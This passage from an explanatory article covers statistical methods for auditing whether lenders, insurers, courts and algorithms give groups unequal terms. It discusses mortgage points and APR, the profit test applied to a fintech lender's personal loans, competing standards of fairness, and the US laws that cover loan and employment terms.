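Auditors usually treat the error as random noise and use it to judge how precise *b* is. Huang and Hooker object that most pricing algorithms contain no noise, since the same customer always gets the same price. The error is the part of the company's formula that the auditor's simpler equation does not reproduce, and it may be larger for one group. They recommend robust standard errors, which most statistics software can calculate and which do not assume that the errors have the same spread for everyone. They tested this on quotes ProPublica had collected for 34 Illinois car insurers.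 The correction changed some standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, raising some and lowering others, so the usual method can both produce false alarms and miss real gaps.

Two groups can have the same average even if a few members of one get much worse terms. To catch this, an auditor can compare the whole distributions with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

*T* = *mn* / (*m* + *n*)² × sum over all borrowers of [*F*<sub>A</sub>(*z*) − *F*<sub>B</sub>(*z*)]².

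There are *m* borrowers in Group A and *n* in Group B. For each borrower's rate *z*, *F*<sub>A</sub>(*z*) is the share of Group A paying that rate or less, and *F*<sub>B</sub>(*z*) is the same share for Group B. To test whether *T* is larger than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the group labels thousands of times and recalculates *T* each time. If she shuffles the labels only among borrowers with similar covariates, the test adjusts for those covariates.

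*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) applies this shuffling test to the prediction errors of credit models, but it works equally well on interest rates. In the paper's simulations, simple descriptive comparisons could mislead when one group was much larger than the other, while the test still distinguished fair models from unfair ones. The statistic is more sensitive to differences in the middle of a distribution than at its ends, so an auditor should also compare the best tenth of offers across groups, and the worst tenth.

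For graded conditions, an ordered model estimates the odds that a person gets a condition stricter than level *k*:

log odds = *b* × group + *c* × covariates − *a*<sub>*k*</sub>.

The model has a separate *a*<sub>*k*</sub> for each level but only one *b*, so it assumes the same odds ratio between the groups at every level. The first-year bail decisions from Dane County roughly fit this assumption. Where the commissioner did not see the PSA, the odds of any cash bail were 1.27 times as high for non-white men as for white men, and the odds of large cash bail were 1.19 times as high. A single ratio between 1.19 and 1.27 would describe the gap fairly well, but each group had fewer than 400 men, so the gap could be due to chance.

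The assumption fails for the effect of the PSA itself in the trial's final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, showing the PSA to the commissioner multiplied the odds of any cash bail by 1.7, but the odds of bail above $500 by only 1.1. A single ratio would hide that most of the change was from no cash bail to small amounts. An auditor should calculate the ratio at each level before relying on one figure.

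### Several options with no natural order

Some decision-makers choose among options that do not run from better to worse, such as different drugs. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, define a fair rule for such choices as one that gives each group the same probability of receiving each option. They measure departures from this with

Δ = ½ × sum over options *k* of |P(option *k* | Group A) − P(option *k* | Group B)|.

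Suppose doctors give 50% of Group A medication, 30% surgery and 20% physical therapy, while Group B gets 30%, 30% and 40%. Δ is half the sum of the absolute differences (20 + 0 + 20 percentage points), or 0.2. At least a fifth of one group would have to switch treatments for the two groups to have the same mix.

FairITR is also a method for training software to make these choices. One neural network picks the option likely to work best for each person. A second network predicts the person's group from the first network's internal calculations, and the first learns to make this prediction difficult. An extra penalty discourages any remaining link between the first network's output and the group.

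Chen and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and three possible strategies, the ordinary method that attracted the most website visits had a Δ of 0.50. Removing the sensitive attribute from its inputs only reduced Δ to 0.48. FairITR reduced Δ to 0.05, while the estimated share of customers who visited the website fell only from 18.40% to 18.31%. In a trial with 19,435 stroke patients and four combinations of aspirin and heparin, FairITR had the lowest Δ and the best estimated results for patients.

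The groups in these tests are poor examples of discrimination. The marketing data divided customers by whether they had bought women's merchandise, and few people would object if a shop sent the two groups different emails. The stroke data divided patients by whether they lived in a rich country.

Δ also makes no adjustment for need. If more patients in Group B have a condition that surgery cannot treat, equal probabilities would harm some of them. An auditor can address this by calculating Δ separately for patients with similar medical needs. Δ is unsuitable for graded conditions because it counts a move from monthly to weekly reporting the same as a move from monthly reporting to a GPS monitor.

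### Interest rates and discount points

US mortgage borrowers can buy discount points to lower their interest rate, and each point costs 1% of the loan. They can also take negative points, accepting a higher rate in return for cash towards closing costs.

*Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) examines about 158,000 FHA home-purchase loans from 2014 and 2015, with data on both rates and points. The table compares each group with white borrowers who had similar credit scores and incomes and used the same lender.

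| Group | Interest rate | Discount points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +3.1 basis points | −0.083 |
| Hispanic | +2.3 basis points | −0.050 |
| Asian | −2.1 basis points | +0.066 |

On a $200,000 loan, the average Black borrower therefore paid about $62 a year more in interest but $166 less up front. An auditor who looked only at rates would report that lenders overcharged Black borrowers, and one who looked only at points would report the opposite. The researchers found that Black, Hispanic and white borrowers with the same interest rate paid almost the same number of points. They concluded that lenders offered all three groups the same trade-off between rate and points, and that Black and Hispanic borrowers more often chose the higher rate, perhaps because they had less cash. They also found no significant racial gap in other fees. The published version, Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), keeps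 the conclusion about rates and points.

The trade-off favored lenders. They can sell a higher-rate mortgage for more, but they passed only part of the extra money on to the borrower. As a result, they earned about $130 more from a Black borrower than from a similar white borrower on a $175,000 loan. Without adjusting for lender, the gap was about $330, because Black borrowers tended to use more expensive lenders. Bhutta and Hizmo thought it unlikely that loan officers steered some borrowers towards higher rates, but could not rule it out.

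Adjusting for points does not fully solve the problem. Suppose half of each group can choose between 4% with one point and 4.25% with none. The other half sees a worse list, with 4.25% for one point and 4.5% for none. On each list, three-quarters of Group A pay for the point, but only a quarter of Group B do. Among borrowers who paid the same number of points, the two groups have equal average rates. But among those with a rate of 4.25%, Group A paid 0.75 points on average and Group B paid 0.25, so lenders seem to favour Group B even though both groups saw the same lists.

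*Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* (Zhang and Willen, 2021) found a similar contradiction in FHA loans from 2018 and 2019. Black and white borrowers with the same rate had paid similar points, but among borrowers with the same points, Black borrowers had higher rates. The researchers therefore developed a test that adjusts for neither. They try to pair each minority borrower with a similar white borrower who could have chosen from the same list of rates and points. Two borrowers cannot form a pair if one paid both a higher rate and more points, because nobody would choose the worse deal from a list that included both. If there is no way to pair everyone, the groups must have seen different lists.

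This test found no difference for FHA loans, which supports Bhutta and Hizmo's finding. But it found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were offered worse lists on conforming loans, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. The disadvantage was at least 1.7 basis points for the average Black borrower and 1.5 for the average Hispanic borrower. These are minimums because the test counts only differences that borrowers' preferences could not explain.

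### What the annual percentage rate leaves out

The annual percentage rate (APR) combines interest, points and most fees into one yearly figure. It does not fully solve the problem of comparing bundles of terms, because the calculation assumes that the borrower keeps the loan for its full length, and most US borrowers sell the house or refinance long before then.

Consider two 30-year loans of $200,000. One has a rate of 4% and costs one point, or $2,000, which makes its APR about 4.08%. The other has a rate of 4.2% and no points, so its APR is 4.2%. A borrower who sells the house after four years would pay about $1,580 more interest on the second loan but save the $2,000, so the second loan would be about $420 cheaper despite its higher APR.

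Bhutta and Hizmo add that lenders often leave negative points out of the APR, so it reflects the borrower's higher rate but not the cash she received in return. In their data from 2014, Black borrowers were 3.7 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have a "high-cost" loan, one with an APR at least 1.5 percentage points above a market benchmark. Bhutta and Hizmo calculated that the small difference in which rates the two groups chose could account for all of this gap.

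An auditor can instead add up the cost in dollars over a stated period. In *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, Popick (2022) estimated group differences in rates, points, lender credits and loan costs together, then combined them into one dollar figure for a $200,000 loan. But he assumed borrowers kept their loans for 30 years, so his figures give interest too much weight, as the APR does. Calculating the cost over 5, 10 and 30 years would show how much this assumption matters.

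No measure of cost includes the benefit of a larger loan. A lender could give one group half as much money at the same APR, so the auditor has to compare loan amounts separately.

### How many people and how many tests

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. They wrote it for yes-or-no predictions, but it has the same form for average terms:

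*n* = 7.85 × (*s*<sub>A</sub>² / *p* + *s*<sub>B</sub>² / (1 − *p*)) / gap².

The standard deviations of the term in the two groups are *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub>, and *p* is Group A's share of the sample. The gap is the difference the auditor wants to detect, minus any difference she will tolerate. The constant 7.85 sets the chance of detecting the gap at 80%, at the usual 5% significance level.

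If interest rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point in each group, an auditor needs about 3,140 loans, half from each group, to detect a gap of 0.1 points. If only 10% of the loans come from Group B, she needs about 8,720. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many loans. When results vary more in one group, Singh and colleagues advise sampling more people from that group.

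A small audit that finds no significant gap is weak evidence that terms are equal. Huang and Hooker therefore reverse the usual test, so that a company passes only if the data show that any gap is within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, as for premiums in Colorado's draft rules, and the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap:

| Interval for the gap | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
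| 1% to 4% | Pass |
| 6% to 12% | Fail |
| 2% to 9% | Not enough information |

This also prevents a company from failing a very large audit over a gap that is statistically significant but trivial. All 34 Illinois insurers failed the researchers' version of the test. The estimated gaps between minority areas and white areas of similar risk ranged from $34 to $158 a year. The risk figures are the averages that insurers disputed. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method rather than a verdict on any company.

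Testing many terms produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated terms and no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. This nearly doubles the sample the auditor needs. She can limit the increase by choosing one main measure in advance, such as total cost over five years, and treating the other terms as leads to follow up. Huang and Hooker would correct for several tests within one company, but not for the number of companies in the audit.

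### Wrong labels and wrong adjustments

Imputed demographics usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose Group B pays $300 more than Group A, but 20% of the people labelled as Group B and 10% of those labelled as Group A belong to the other group. The auditor will then measure a gap of (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) × $300, or $210.

This calculation works only if the errors in labelling borrowers' race are unrelated to the terms they receive. Methods that use addresses are better at identifying Black borrowers in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If lenders charge more in those neighbourhoods, the people correctly labelled as Black will be the ones who pay most, and the measured gap may be too large. A bigger sample will not correct this bias. If possible, the auditor should ask a random sample of customers for their race and use the answers to estimate the errors.

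An auditor can also hide a gap by adjusting for something the lender decided. Suppose a lender charges everyone 10% on three-year loans and 13% on five-year loans, but gives the shorter loan to 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B. Group A pays 10.6% on average and Group B pays 12.4%. If the auditor adjusts for loan length, the 1.8-percentage-point gap disappears, even though the lender chose who got the more expensive loans.

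Some of these variables look like ordinary covariates. The loan-to-value ratio, for example, depends partly on how much the lender agreed to lend, so the auditor can calculate it from the amount the applicant requested instead. A lender's own risk score may also reflect past terms. The profit test in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) instead compares what lenders earn from each group.

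Adjusting for loan length is reasonable if borrowers chose it freely. Often the borrower and the lender both influenced it, and then the auditor should report the gap with and without the adjustment. In the example, the two figures would show that the lender charges the groups the same price for the same loan but gives them different loans.

### Why the two audits need each other

An auditor who compares only approved people can miss overcharging if the lender holds one group to a stricter approval standard. Zhang (2010) simulated such a case in *Fair Lending Analysis of Mortgage Pricing*. The table gives a simpler version, with 30 applicants from each group at each credit score.

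| Credit score | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 780 | 6% | 6.5% |
| 720 | 7% | 7.5% |
| 660 | 8% | Refused |
| Average rate of approved applicants | 7% | 7% |

Everyone approved in Group B pays half a point more than someone in Group A with the same credit score. The average rates match because the lender rejected the Group B applicants who would have paid the most. An approval audit would flag the lender because the adverse impact ratio is 0.67. Comparing people with the same score would also reveal the overcharge, but only if the auditor can see the scores. If the lender's stricter limit used something missing from the auditor's data, such as savings, this comparison would not fully reveal the overcharge.

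Zhang could check the effect of selection at one national bank because its records included prices for refused applications. Minority applicants' average APR was 39 basis points higher than other applicants', but the gap was 5 basis points among completed loans. After adjustment for credit score, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio, the minority group's APR was lower, by 27 basis points among all applicants and 39 among completed loans. The unadjusted gaps therefore do not show that the bank was hiding overcharging. Using only completed loans changed the adjusted estimate by 12 basis points, though the prices for refused applications may have been incomplete.

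A statistical correction called a selection model estimates approval and price together. For approved people, it assumes

average rate = *c* × covariates + *ρσλ*.

The last part is the correction, in which *λ* is larger for people who had less chance of approval, *σ* is the spread of rates that the covariates do not explain, and *ρ* is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on approval and on price. At this bank, one way of estimating the model put the minority group's APR 48 basis points lower, and another put it 18 higher, though not significantly. Approval and pricing were hard to separate because the same covariates explained both. Where the lender's process allows it, it is better to record a price for every applicant before the lender decides whom to refuse.

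Selection can also make a group's terms appear to worsen when they haven't. Suppose another lender sets rates of 6%, 7% and 8% for the three credit scores in both groups, but at first refuses everyone with a score of 660. Group B's average rate is 6.5%. The lender then starts approving Group B applicants with that score, at 8%, and the group's average rises to 7%. Nobody's offer has got worse, and 30 more people can borrow. An auditor who looked only at average rates would report that Group B's terms had worsened by half a percentage point. She should compare the rates of people whom the lender would have approved under both policies, as Fuster and colleagues did for their two models.

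Outcomes are missing for refused applicants too, so a model that looks fair among approved borrowers may not be fair to all applicants, according to *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024).

Popick's figures for 2020 mortgages show how much the choice of audit can matter. Each figure is the adjusted difference between a group and white applicants or borrowers. Conventional loans here are those without FHA insurance, excluding very large ones.

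| Home-purchase loans | Extra denials, Black | Extra cost, Black | Extra denials, Hispanic | Extra cost, Hispanic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 1.9 percentage points | $1,583 | 1.3 percentage points | $1,725 |
| FHA | 4.4 percentage points | $541 | 3.0 percentage points | $26 |

Popick cautions that lenders may have used legitimate factors missing from the data, such as job stability, so these gaps do not prove discrimination. But an auditor would investigate FHA loans first if they looked only at denials, and conventional loans first if they looked only at costs.

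## When a difference in terms is unfair

A decision-maker could defend almost every gap described so far by arguing that terms should differ when people differ in risk, need or preference. A borrower who is more likely to default costs the lender more. A patient in severe pain needs more medicine than one with a mild ache, and someone who chooses a four-day week will usually earn less than a colleague who works five. If one group has more people in any of these situations, its average terms will differ even if the decision-maker treats everybody fairly, so a raw gap is weak evidence of unfairness.

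Corbett-Davies and Goel defend this view for risk. They argue that decision-makers should often estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can, then treat people with similar risk alike, whatever their group. They accept exceptions, such as when a bank might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

The objection is right about raw gaps, but to justify any particular gap, the decision-maker still has to show that the difference in risk or need is real and large enough to explain the terms. Whether a gap is fair also depends on what the terms should match, and there are several plausible answers.

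### One applicant, four standards

Suppose Nadia asks for $10,000 for one year to replace the van she uses for work. The lender pays 4% for its funds and recovers nothing after a default, so it breaks even when

(1 − *P*)(1 + *R*) = 1.04,

where *P* is the chance of default and *R* is the interest rate. Among all its borrowers, 5% default. Among people with Nadia's income and credit history, 10% default, but this is an average of 8% for women and 12% for men.

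| Standard | Nadia's offer |
| --- | --- |
| Equal terms for everyone | $10,000 at 9.5% |
| Equal terms for similar people | $10,000 at 15.6% |
| Terms that match true risk | $10,000 at 13.0% |
| Terms that serve her outcome | Depends on what the loan would do for her |

Equal terms give Nadia the lowest rate on the full $10,000, but safer borrowers pay more. Someone with a 1% risk would pay 9.5% instead of about 5.1%. If that borrower goes to another lender, the average risk of the remaining borrowers rises, and so does the rate they share. In health care, this standard would mean giving every patient the same dose, which would be absurd.

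Under the second standard, Nadia pays the same as a man with her income and credit history. The result depends on which facts the auditor uses to judge two people similar. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender avoids minority neighbourhoods. An auditor who compared only people in the same neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lender discriminates through the choice of neighbourhood.

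The third standard lowers Nadia's rate to 13.0% and raises the rate for a man with the same record to 18.2%. But her "true" risk of 8% is an average for women like her. If the lender also knew that she had a long contract with a reliable customer, it might estimate 3%. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a lender can exploit this by using only coarse information, such as the neighbourhood. Its risk estimates could be correct on average for every group, yet it would refuse reliable minority applicants in high-risk areas.

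For the fourth standard, suppose a $6,000 loan would cut Nadia's risk of default to 4%, so the lender could charge 8.3%. This is a better offer if she can find a suitable van for $6,000, but otherwise she ends up with a debt and no van. She probably knows more than the lender does about whether she can find one at that price.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints. Nadia makes a comparative complaint if she objects that a similar man got a lower rate. If she objects that the lender sold her a loan she could never repay, her complaint is non-comparative, and it would be just as strong if everyone had received the same loan.

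A lender has to choose between standards of fairness. *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing* (2024) cites a proof by Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei that, in general, no two of four standards for prices can hold at once. The standards are that two groups face the same price, that they buy at the same rate, that they gain the same average benefit from buying, and that the people who do not buy value the product equally in both groups. If men are willing to pay more than women for a loan, for instance, a single rate will attract a larger share of men, and attracting equal shares will require two different rates. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) adopts equal participation because it directly measures the effect of prices on who takes part, but an auditor more concerned with the cost to each borrower could reasonably choose equal prices.

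### Dividing $50,000 between two borrowers

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested what ordinary people consider fair. American participants imagined a loan officer with only $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted the full amount. They saw how likely each applicant was to repay, then rated three decisions from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair): giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting the money equally, or splitting it in proportion to the two rates.

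The first experiment had 200 participants and did not mention race.

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Statistically significant results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Proportional fairest; equal fairer than all to one |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional fairest |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional and all to one both fairer than equal |
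| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional fairer than equal |

In the second experiment, 1,800 other participants learned that both applicants were men, one Black and one white. In every case, they rated the proportional split as fairer than giving everything to one man. They also rated it as fairer than the equal split, except when the repayment rates were closest. When the rates were far apart, participants preferred giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate over an equal split, but only if he was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

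Yes-or-no labels are not enough to study this question, because they would record two approvals for each split, equal or proportional, although participants usually saw a clear difference between the splits.

The proportional split may have been popular partly because it looks like a compromise between the other two. Participants also did not see an interest rate or learn what a partial loan could achieve. With repayment rates of 90% and 10%, the proportional split lends $5,000 to a man who would probably default, which may leave him worse off. It also lowers the expected repayment from $45,000 to $41,000, before interest. Most participants were white, and each earned 20 cents. The results are evidence about public opinion in 2018, and a majority can be wrong about what is fair.

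### Which direction is worse

Before calling one group's terms worse, an auditor has to know whether a higher or lower value is worse. This is usually obvious for price, because nobody wants to pay more for the same loan. But with quantities, people can get too much as well as too little. In the German Credit data, men's larger loans seemed to cause some defaults, and the higher opioid doses that white Medicare patients received may have put them in more danger. A longer stay in a nursing facility can help a patient recover or keep her there when she could manage at home.

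If the auditor knows what each person needs, she should measure how far what they get is from that amount, not only the gap between groups. Suppose everyone in two groups needs 30 hours of home care a week. Everyone in Group A gets 30 hours, while half of Group B gets 15 and the other half gets 45. The averages are equal, but everyone in Group B gets the wrong amount. If she does not know what people need, she should call the terms larger or longer rather than better.

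Equal prices can also do harm. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus, 2020) points out that a seller who varies prices may reach people who could not afford a uniform price. The paper tests this on vaccine subsidies and microcredit interest rates, and finds potential benefits in both. An auditor who objects to unequal prices should therefore check who could still buy if prices were equal.

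### The profit test

An auditor can judge whether a higher price matches a higher risk by calculating what the lender earned after the loans have ended. The economist Gary Becker proposed the idea behind this profit test. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to every group should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group more than its risk required.

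Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to each of two groups, and borrowers who default pay nothing.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rate | 20% | 22% |
| Defaults | 10 | 12 |
| Total repaid | $108,000 | $107,360 |
| Lender's return | 8.0% | 7.4% |

Group B's higher rate does not cover its extra defaults. The lender would have to charge 22.7% to earn 8% from Group B. An auditor who looked only at rates would conclude that the lender overcharged Group B, but by the profit test it appears to have undercharged them.

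For loans with monthly payments, the return is the rate *i* that solves

amount lent = sum over months *t* of payments received in month *t* / (1 + *i*)^*t*.

This gives a monthly rate, which the auditor converts to a yearly one. The result, called the internal rate of return, accounts for when the money arrives and does not depend on the size of the loans.

Comparing default rates is simpler but can mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk is below 10%. Among approved applicants in Group A, half have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so 5% of them default. In Group B, a quarter have a 2% risk and the rest have an 8% risk, so 6.5% default. An auditor might conclude that the lender was more lenient with Group B, although both groups faced the same cut-off. This is called the problem of inframarginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality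 in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can produce misleading results in practice.

The profit test largely avoids the problem if the lender aims for the same expected return on every loan, because a group's average return then does not depend on its mix of safe and risky borrowers. On car loans, minority borrowers paid higher rates and defaulted less often, both of which raise the lender's return.

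### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied the profit test to a large US fintech platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They mainly used data on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including each borrower's monthly payments. Unusually for outside auditors, they also had every variable the lender used to estimate risk.

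The lender could not legally ask borrowers their race or sex, so the researchers used imputed probabilities of belonging to each group rather than assigning each borrower to one. If a borrower had a 70% chance of being Black, her loan counted as 0.7 of a loan to a Black borrower. They then combined each group's payments and calculated the lender's return.

| Group | Average yearly rate (APR) | Average loan | Default rate | Lender's return |
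| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 20.2% | $8,668 | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White | 19.4% | $9,402 | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | $8,459 | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | $11,334 | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | $9,077 | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| Women | 19.6% | $9,418 | 10.5% | 9.1% |

An auditor who compared only rates would conclude that Black borrowers got a worse deal than white borrowers and that women and men got about the same deal. By the profit test, Black borrowers got a better deal than white borrowers, because the extra 0.8 points they paid did not cover the higher losses on their loans. Women got a worse deal than men, because they paid almost the same rate but defaulted less often.

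Coots and colleagues checked whether the lender had good reason to accept lower returns from some groups. A cautious lender wants a higher return on a riskier loan, so it might deliberately earn less from a safer group. This lender set higher target returns for riskier loans. But Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest targets and the largest losses, so caution should have made their loans slightly more profitable. Caution could not have mattered much anyway, because the groups' average targets all lie between about 6.7% and 6.8% in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, an earlier version of the paper.

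Men and Black borrowers might also have been better at shopping around, accepting only the offers that were good for them. To test this, the researchers used the applications of everyone the lender had approved, including people who turned the loan down. They estimated each loan's return from its amount, its rate and the applicant's risk, as if everyone had accepted the loan they first requested. The gaps between groups remained. The estimate involves some guesswork, because nobody knows how the people who declined would have repaid. In separate data from 2021 to 2023, Black applicants accepted 16.4% of their offers and white applicants accepted 13.4%, which gives little sign that Black applicants were choosier. Men did accept fewer of their offers than women, 13.8% compared with 15.4%.

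The most likely explanation is that the lender's software misjudged risk. The lender would not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same variables, without race or sex. Their model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. It was accurate for men and for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The lender's prices fit this pattern, since among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

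A general test of accuracy would probably have missed these errors. Coots and colleagues measured how well their model ranked borrowers by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.665 without race and sex, and 0.667 with them.

The researchers do not know why the errors occurred. One possibility is that borrowers with the same income differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money runs short. Similarly, according to Gies College of Business (2025), Liu and Liang found that credit scores disadvantage women in subprime borrowing.

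These results come from one lender, and most repayments came during the pandemic, when job losses and relief payments may have affected groups differently. The direction of the gap may also vary between markets. In mortgages, Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than their risk could explain.

The profit test also takes each group's risk as given. If some Black borrowers default because earlier lenders overcharged them or their families have less wealth to fall back on, a price that fully matches their risk makes them pay for that disadvantage again. The lower return on their loans shows this lender charged them less than their measured risk implied. Whether that was unfair to anyone depends on which standard the auditor accepts.

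### Correcting the prices

Adding race and sex to the model corrected its errors. Coots and colleagues estimated what would happen if the lender used this version:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average APR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | −3 percentage points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 percentage point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 percentage points | +0.3 points |
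| Women | +1.5 percentage points | Little change |

On the average loan to a Black borrower, the higher rate would add about $130 in interest over three years. Women would gain mainly from more approvals.

But US lenders are not allowed to use this model, because the federal rule on credit decisions, CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, forbids them to consider race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction". With the information it has, the lender cannot charge equally risky people the same price if it ignores race and sex.

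Whether or not a lender uses race and sex to set terms, someone has a reasonable complaint. If it ignores sex, a woman pays more because men default more often. If it uses race, a Black borrower who will repay in full pays more because other Black borrowers default. Lenders already generalise in this way from income and credit history, so the disagreement is about whether race and sex are different. People cannot change their race as they might improve a credit score, and lenders have a long history of using race to exclude people.

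Corbett-Davies and Goel would allow decision-makers to use such characteristics where they make risk estimates more accurate. Their best example is from criminal justice, where men tend to go on to commit violent crimes more often than women with similar records. A tool that ignores sex can therefore make women look more dangerous than they are. Some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for women and men.

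A one-way correction is another option. The federal rule lets a statistically sound credit score use an applicant's age, but not to the disadvantage of anyone aged 62 or over. A similar rule for sex could let lenders correct the overestimate for women without raising anyone's estimated risk, though lenders would have to accept lower profits or recover the money from other customers. Lenders could also look for new inputs that explain the difference between groups, but Coots and colleagues doubt that these would be easy to find or collect. In *Differential validity in fair lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2026) argue that regulators should explicitly recognise when risk scores are less valid for some groups than for others.

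New Jersey adopted a rule in December 2025 under which a neutral policy can be illegal if it affects one group more harshly. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in federal court in September 2026 to block the rule. As Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, the association argues that the surest way for lenders to comply is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled when the article appeared.

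Coots and colleagues define discrimination much as New Jersey does, as a price gap between groups that creditworthiness cannot explain, whether or not the lender intended it. Federal credit rules, by contrast, stopped recognising unintended effects as a basis for liability in July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The change affects which price gaps are illegal under those rules, but it does not make women's loans any better value.

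### Refusals that the profit test misses

Coots and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect unfair refusals. A lender could refuse some minority applicants at random and give fair prices to the rest. Its returns would be equal across groups, and the people it refused would not appear in the calculation.

For approvals, an auditor can combine two tests that are each unreliable alone: comparing groups' approval rates and comparing how often their approved members repay. Suppose a lender approves one group less often, although the group's approved members repay more often. Gaebler and Goel prove in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the lender must be holding this group to a stricter standard, provided that the group's share of applicants either steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. The combined test would detect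 a stricter cut-off for minority applicants. It could still miss random refusals, because these lower a group's approval rate without changing how often its approved members repay.

### Choice, bargaining and steering

The objection that people prefer different terms is the hardest to assess, because a signed contract looks like proof that the person wanted its terms, and sometimes it is. If two borrowers see the same list of mortgage rates and discount points, and one takes a higher rate to keep her cash, the difference in their terms reflects her choice. But she may have made that choice because she had few savings.

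Bargaining is different. Suppose a lender quotes everyone 15% but lowers the rate to 12% for anyone who asks. If 60% of men and 30% of women ask, men pay 13.2% on average and women pay 14.1%. The lender applies the same policy to everyone, but the women who paid 15% did not prefer that rate, since they could have had the same loan for less. An auditor who compared only people who had asked would find no gap. The profit test would show a gap because the lender would earn more from women than from equally risky men.

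Coots and colleagues note that US courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for unequal loan prices. This weakens the lender's possible defense that it has to match competitors' offers for customers who shop around. Software could also make the problem worse by predicting who will not shop around, a possibility that Bartlett and colleagues raised for mortgages. The customer's weaker position would then affect the price before she could bargain.

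In steering, the customer never sees the better offer. The borrowers whom Countrywide allegedly steered into subprime loans could not have chosen prime loans that nobody offered them. An auditor should therefore record the alternatives each person saw. If someone accepted a deal that was worse in every respect than another she qualified for, preference is a poor explanation. In hiring, the auditor could check whether the employer gave women and men the same choice between higher pay and shorter hours. If the employer offered women only part-time work, their acceptance is weak evidence of the hours they wanted.

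## What laws and required records cover

Equal approval rates have never been a complete defence for a US lender or employer, because the main federal discrimination laws also cover terms.

| Law | Words that reach terms | Claims about unintended effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | "compensation, terms, conditions, or privileges of employment" | The statute allows them, but the EEOC plans to rescind its guidelines |
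| Fair Housing Act (1968) | "terms or conditions" of a home loan; "terms, conditions, or privileges" of a sale or rental | The Supreme Court allowed them in 2015, but the housing department proposed repealing its own rule in January 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | "any aspect of a credit transaction" | The CFPB rejects them, and the courts have not settled the question |

*Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes the complaints that led Congress to pass the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. One was that lenders made single women find a male co-signer for a mortgage. These women could get a loan, but only on a condition that single men did not face. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the law, lists "terms of credit" among the aspects of a credit transaction it covers.

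A worker can sue over a small difference in terms if the employer intended it. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant alleged that her department had transferred her because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular schedule and her take-home car. The Supreme Court held that she had to show some harm to the terms of her job, but not significant harm.

### When a counteroffer counts as a refusal

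Under Regulation B, a lender takes "adverse action" if it refuses to lend "in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested", unless it makes a counteroffer and the applicant accepts it. Mortgage lenders similarly report a counteroffer to the government as a denial if the applicant turns it down or does not reply, and as a loan if the applicant accepts and the loan goes through.

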